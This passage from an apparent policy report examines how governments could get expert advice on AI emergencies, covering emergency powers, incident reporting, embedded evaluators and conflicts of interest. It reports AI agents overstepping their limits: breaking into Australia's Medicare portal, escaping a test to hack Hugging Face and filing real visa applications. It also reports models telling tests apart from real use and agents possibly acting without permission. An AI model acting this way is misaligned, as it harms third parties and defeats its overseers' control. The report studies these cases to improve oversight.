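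One criticism concerns the report's scope. The first edition discussed bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the second covers only "emerging risks" from the most advanced systems. The choice is partly a value judgement, because a minister who reads only the second edition may conclude that biased hiring software matters less than a future loss of control over AI. Bengio and colleagues reply that the UN panel covers the broader subjects and that their own analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest. This division of labour is reasonable if ministers read both.

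The report's broad agreement also has a drawback, since a text that so many experts can accept may exclude very little. The 2026 edition finds it plausible that AI progress will slow, continue or accelerate dramatically by 2030. It uses forecasts and scenarios from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which are meant to make it more specific than the first edition. Contributors do not have to endorse every sentence, and they include Arvind Narayanan, who doubts many predictions of catastrophe, and Geoffrey Hinton, who takes them very seriously.

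A more serious concern is that the same people advise several bodies. Bengio chairs this report, co-chairs the UN panel, belongs to the EU panel and was on AISI's advisory board in mid-2026. At least three others who worked on the report, Maksym Andriushchenko, Charlotte Stix and Fredrik Heintz, are also on the EU panel. The field has a limited number of suitable experts, and sharing them saves time, but ministers should not treat agreement among these bodies as several independent opinions. SAGE had a similar weakness in early 2020, when modellers from two universities dominated its main modelling group.

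### Who would convene experts in an emergency

Suppose an AI agent were spreading through hospital computers and nobody knew whether a person was directing it. British ministers would need to learn within hours what it was doing, how to stop it and which services would fail if they switched the systems off. COBR would normally direct the response. The National Cyber Security Centre would handle the intrusion, and AISI would probably know most about the model.

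The GCSA could also convene SAGE, which has no fixed subject and has already advised on a pandemic and a nuclear accident. SAGE could bring in engineers, doctors and behavioural scientists to work out how a failure in one service would affect others. But its usual methods would be too slow on the first day. Graham Medley estimated that reaching a consensus in 2020 took up to two days, and an AI agent could do a great deal of damage in that time. AISI and the cyber centre would be better placed to advise in the first hours, and SAGE could take on the wider questions after that. The GCSA would need to find and vet the experts beforehand.

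The government has only recently begun to plan for this. In February 2026 an MP asked what mechanisms coordinated preparations across government for a loss of control over AI. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied on 5 March by describing AISI's research and a fund of up to £27 million for work to make AI behave as intended. He added that the government would legislate where there was evidence of serious gaps. Research may make an emergency less likely, but officials would still need to know whom to call if one began.

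By October the Cabinet Office had given more detail. AISI and the cyber centre, it said, were working on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments normally plan for. It also promised to look at how companies and operators might report near misses, and whether to use a bill on cyber security to protect essential services from a loss of control. None of this settled who would convene the experts. Burnham's new cabinet committee can choose someone, but it is made up of ministers and cannot take the place of scientific advice.

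### Proposals for emergency powers

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed a plan for AI emergencies in September 2025, based on the UK's approach to biological threats. A summary by the law firm Whittaker, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, lists the plan's four aims: anticipating threats, preventing them, rehearsing a response with AI companies, and responding quickly. The centre argued that ministers lacked the powers they would need in a crisis and that companies' voluntary promises were "imperfect and fragile". It wanted a law requiring companies to report serious incidents. It also wanted ministers to be able to demand information from a company, direct its actions and restrict access to a model in an emergency.

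Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, focused on cooperation between countries. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) think rivalry between the United States and China makes a strong agreement almost impossible until a crisis changes what governments will accept. They cite the nuclear safety rules that followed Chernobyl and the banking rules that followed the 2008 crash. They want governments to draft treaties in advance, agree on unacceptable risks and prepare ways to shut down a model. They would give institutes such as AISI a formal role in responding to a crisis. Each government would also decide beforehand which events would trigger its emergency powers, and remain democratically accountable for using them.

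Giving AISI a formal crisis role would help, because officials would not have to argue about who was in charge. But it could make AISI's ordinary work harder, because companies might share less with an institute that could later help shut down their products. AISI would also find it difficult to judge a crisis impartially while running the response, a problem that Sweden's public health agency and Northern Ireland's chief medical officer both had during the pandemic. A safer arrangement would be for AISI to advise and ministers to give the orders.

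Triggers have a different weakness. Suppose that officials test for a dangerous ability every week, and that each test has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

1 − 0.99^52 ≈ 41 per cent

A trigger can also fail to go off. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. Triggers are still useful because a rule written before a crisis is harder to weaken under pressure, as the FDA found with its two-month standard for vaccine trials. The best arrangement would be a low threshold for convening experts, since an unnecessary meeting does little harm, and a much higher one for switching off a model that hospitals rely on.

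Emergency powers could also be misused. A government able to restrict a chatbot during an attack might be tempted to do so during a scandal. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets British ministers make emergency regulations, which lapse within seven days unless Parliament approves them and after 30 days in any case. Similar limits would suit powers over AI and would cause little delay, because Parliament votes after the regulations take effect.

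No British law could fully control a model that runs on computers abroad, or recall one that people have already downloaded. Other governments are therefore proposing international bodies. Finland and Norway, joined by 20 other countries, want one to monitor AI safety, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The EU supports them, but the US government opposes international regulation, and Trump has called the idea that AI threatens human existence a "hoax". Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI, and several campaign groups have asked EU leaders to support it, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Without American support, neither body could make an American company shut down a model running in the United States, so British ministers would have to ask the company or the US government to do it.

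## Advising governments when the expertise sits inside AI companies

In early 2020, SAGE did not know how many people had caught COVID-19 because almost nobody was being tested, whereas advisers on AI often lack information that a company already has. A minister who wants an AI company to shut down a model, for example, will usually also have to ask the company what the model has been doing.

Companies use new models themselves before they release them. A January 2025 paper published by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI, argues that models can be dangerous before release, so testing them just before release is not enough. Companies also know how they trained a model, including the number of operations it took. The EU uses this number to identify systemic risk, but outsiders can only estimate it.

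Companies also hold the results of internal tests and monitoring. METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of AI automating AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its reviewers saw five passages omitted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its first review, in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a survey with too few people and poorly framed questions. A government adviser with only the public version could have criticised the survey but would not have known what was in the missing passages.

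### The Medicare breach

Incident records are the hardest information for outsiders to request, because outsiders may not know that anything has happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government later gave to parliament, to reconstruct what happened next.

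| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | – |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 29 |
| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 9 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 3 |
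| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 1 |

Advice usually begins with a commission, but no minister could commission advice on a breach that nobody in government knew about. The information was in OpenAI's own logs, but the company found the breach only when it looked back over billions of test and training runs. The information then took about four weeks to get from OpenAI's security team to the Australian government.

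The third delay was the government's fault as well as OpenAI's. The company had written to an address meant for security tips from the public, and Services Australia's staff did not see the email until the next afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The AI Safety Institute, the body best placed to explain an AI agent's behaviour to ministers, did not hear of it for four more days. Still, OpenAI's two delays made up 83 of the 92 days that passed after the breach before the prime minister's office heard of it.

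When advisers did start work, they depended on OpenAI for much of their evidence. Australia's security agencies had not detected the breach. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Katy Gallagher, the government services minister, said officials had not been confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them. The government then assured the public that the agent had seen only aggregate statistics and no individual's medical data. This was probably true, but a company with more to hide could have given ministers the same reassurance.

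Officials then quickly closed the portal and moved its data. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that a taskforce would investigate whether the breach was illegal and whether the law needed to change. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of AI-related cyber risks. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that officials are to consider deadlines for reporting incidents, but companies have no new duty yet.

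A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within three days of recording it, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, at least 26 days earlier. The deadline would not have shortened the previous 54 days, when the evidence was in the logs but nobody had examined it. To shorten that period, a law would also have to require companies to monitor their agents as they run.

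### The Hugging Face incident

The UN panel's first brief was about the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data. The press covered the incident widely, so British ministers did not have to wait for a company to email them about it, but they lacked an assessment of what it meant for Britain.

On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what companies must report after an incident, whether the government is confident in their safety tests, and whether voluntary commitments are still sufficient. A government could usefully have put the same questions to its own advisers in July.

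Three days later, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that AI agents had gone beyond their operators' intentions in several incidents over the summer. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported one such incident of its own, so a public body that tests agents can lose control of them too. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to the Commons business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which left open whether voluntary commitments were enough.

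MPs also found it hard to question AISI, the government's main adviser. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director on 7 September that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and had then offered a date when MPs would be away.

Outside researchers got some access to the evidence. METR briefly and independently investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together, and its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September. METR's role was close to that of an air accident investigator, except that air accident investigators have a legal right to the wreckage and flight recorders.

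### Voluntary testing and legal powers

AISI depends on voluntary cooperation. According to Computer Weekly, MPs were concerned in 2024 by suggestions that the institute could not get unreleased models to test, although companies had agreed in November 2023 to provide them. Access has since improved, and by April 2026 AISI had tested more than 30 models, according to a parliamentary answer by Narayan. When companies cooperate, their engineers can explain how a model works and fix a fault the same week, which a legal demand might not achieve.

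But a company can still refuse to share its models, or choose which ones to share. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. For example, AISI has no legal right to access models, incident reporting is not mandatory, and there is no power to halt a release. The committee also warns that nothing guarantees action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It wants laws to fill the gaps, but acknowledges that most of the leading developers are outside British jurisdiction.

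The EU already has such powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the provider. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for giving the Commission false answers.

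The Act's power to demand documents has two weaknesses. First, the Act exempts much research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests from which agents escaped. Second, officials have to know what to ask for. An Australian official with the same powers would have had no reason to ask OpenAI about Medicare before 10 September. Such a power is therefore most useful alongside a duty to report incidents, which the Act imposes on providers of models with systemic risk.

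The US government has asked AI developers to report incidents without passing a law that requires it. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website when it was supposed to be using a practice copy. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a White House task force responded by saying that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it appointed an official to design a process for doing so. Federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents. Anthropic had reported the visa applications itself, so the case cannot show what would happen with a company that preferred not to disclose an incident.

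### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as staff. The evaluator can notice problems that no official would know to ask about. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to employees.

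On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work on these terms, and compared the team to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is inside | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope |
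| Who chose them | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who may redact | Anthropic, which describes its right as narrow | OpenAI, for confidential information |
| Who may publish | METR, with no company veto | Each group, but OpenAI can request a delay |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. The right to redact has turned out to matter more than Anthropic's lack of a veto over METR, which received most of the attention, for example in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

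In November 2026, METR published its first assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement about redactions. METR could freely share its most general conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and list much of what was missing. It also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's choice among them.

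Anthropic withheld the evidence because it could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, especially for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly. But it is a much weaker reason for withholding the evidence from governments, which could read it in confidence, as long as officials did not share it with advisers such as the technology executives on PCAST.

METR has been unusually open about how much it needs AI companies' goodwill. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and told it how they monitored those models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that any of the four could have withdrawn from the project silently before approving the release of its information. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were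 neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main findings. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though a minister deciding which company's model to buy for hospitals would have wanted them.

METR stands by its conclusions, including the uncomfortable one that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small operations without anyone's knowledge or permission. It is funded by donations but discloses that the companies supply the access and computing credits it uses. Accenture, a consulting firm that will also evaluate Anthropic's models, has a more obvious conflict of interest because it helps businesses and governments adopt AI. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, which averages at least $200 million a year each, about twice AISI's whole budget. Anthropic acknowledges there is still no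 settled way to pay for independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see.

In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If evaluators use repeatable tests, AISI could check some of their results on a released model without seeing the redacted evidence.

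### What happened with bank examiners and Boeing

There is good evidence that examining banks makes them safer. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) studies a natural experiment from 1983, when a regional office that supervised American savings institutions moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its examiners quit rather than move, and examinations became less frequent. The institutions in that region then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them failed.

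Examiners who work inside a bank can also become too deferential to it. After the 2008 crash, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out what its supervisors had missed. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) describes staff who feared speaking up and examiners who deferred to the banks they were supposed to question. Beim relied on interviews at one institution, so he could not measure how common this was. METR's account of its own caution in early 2026 is similar, although its staff were not yet working in AI companies' offices on the current terms.

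Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners fails on legal power, the most important point. A bank cannot choose its examiners, send them away or refuse to show them its accounts, whereas no law requires Anthropic to keep METR. METR has an advantage in being able to publish, since bank examiners' findings are normally secret. But bank examiners have agreed measures, such as how much capital a bank holds against its losses, while nobody has an equivalent measure of whether an AI model will obey its operators.

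A proposal in the US Congress would come closer to bank supervision. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Companies could not choose the evaluators, who could warn officials directly. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and a political appointee might pressure the evaluators, as happened to scientists at the CDC in 2020, a problem METR's staff do not have.

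Boeing's 737 MAX is a warning about letting a company's own staff do the regulator's work. The Federal Aviation Administration had authorised some Boeing employees to check on its behalf that aircraft met safety rules. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor had caused software to push the nose down repeatedly.

The House transportation committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not understood the aircraft's MCAS flight-control software. In a Boeing simulator test in 2012, a pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency. In a 2016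 internal survey, 39 per cent of the Boeing employees who replied said they had experienced undue pressure.

Unlike those employees, embedded evaluators are not paid by the company and do not approve its products. AI companies' own risk reports are a closer parallel, because the people who write them work for the company and decide which tests to mention. But the aviation regulator could have grounded the aircraft or refused to certify it, whereas AI models do not need certification from any British or American regulator. Boeing's case shows that even a regulator with those powers can make a bad decision if the company's staff withhold the key result.

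### Moving between companies and government

Governments can also hire people who already understand the companies. The AI Security Institute has recruited many of its technical staff from industry, and it lists former team leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its own leaders. Jade Leung ran OpenAI's governance team before she became the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She stepped back from those full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says she would combine two new government roles with a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

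The case for hiring someone like Leung is strong. Japan's nuclear regulators were captured partly because they knew less about the plants than the companies did, and a former insider is harder to mislead. She can also tell a minister which documents a company is likely to have. But a former employee may share the company's view of which risks matter and may one day want to work in the industry again. None of this is evidence that Leung's advice was biased. Inside knowledge also goes out of date, so AISI has to keep recruiting and will always have some staff who left a company recently.

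Research on banking gives some reason not to assume that people who go back to industry were lenient with it while in government. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) traced the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them left for private jobs when enforcement was stricter. This fits better with the idea that banks want people who understand complicated rules than with the theory that regulators go easy on banks in return for jobs. However, banks' demand for this knowledge could tempt regulators to make rules more complicated than necessary.

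Matt Clifford's case is harder because he held two positions at once. A former AI adviser to the prime minister, he chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research, much of it involving AI. In 2026 he took what Onwurah, in her letter, called a global lobbying role with Anthropic, while planning to remain ARIA's chair. She called this a "clear conflict of interest" and asked how the government had assessed it.

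The arrangement can be defended on the grounds that ARIA does not regulate Anthropic, ARIA's programme directors choose most of the research it funds, and Clifford could withdraw from any decision that affects the company. A rule against all such links would also exclude many of the people who know the field best. But someone who withdraws from a decision still knows what he has learned, and Onwurah asked how the government would prevent commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, even unintentionally. A chair also helps to set an agency's direction, which influences many decisions that do not mention any company.

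The best evidence on whether financial ties to companies affect advice comes from the FDA's drug advisory committees. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed the votes of almost 1,400 members between 1997 and 2011. Members with no financial ties had about a 52 per cent chance of voting for a drug, compared with about 63 per cent for members with ties only to the company that made it and 84 per cent for those who had served on advisory boards only for that company. Members with ties to both that company and its competitors showed no such bias.

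These results do not prove that money changed votes, because a company may seek out experts who already like its drug. The earlier study *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) found that excluding members with conflicts would not have reversed the majority at any of the meetings it examined, so ties to a single company can matter without deciding the outcome.

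On this evidence, Clifford's current role with one company is more worrying than Leung's past job at another. The comparison with the FDA is loose, because ARIA's chair does not vote on whether the public may use Anthropic's models. FDA committee members also vote on a question someone else set, using trial data the company had to submit. An adviser on AI may influence which questions ministers consider, and nobody can measure that influence by counting votes.

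Researchers who study AI policy worry about this kind of influence most. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts about how regulatory capture might occur. Fifteen mentioned companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, and nine mentioned control over information. The sample is small, and the counts reflect experts' concerns rather than how often capture occurs. A House of Lords committee had similar concerns and wanted stronger safeguards in the science department against "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink", according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*.

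People who leave a company and do not join the government can help correct this. On 13 October 2026, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs about the safety concerns that had led them to leave. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes how the MPs then put this evidence to current staff from four companies, and heard from AISI and senior officials last. Former employees may exaggerate or have grievances, so it was sensible to let the companies answer at once. Their evidence is also limited to what they saw before they left. The committee later listed weak protection for whistleblowers among the ten gaps it identified. An employee who knew about the Medicare breach in August could have told the Australian government weeks before OpenAI did, but would have risked their career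 by doing so.
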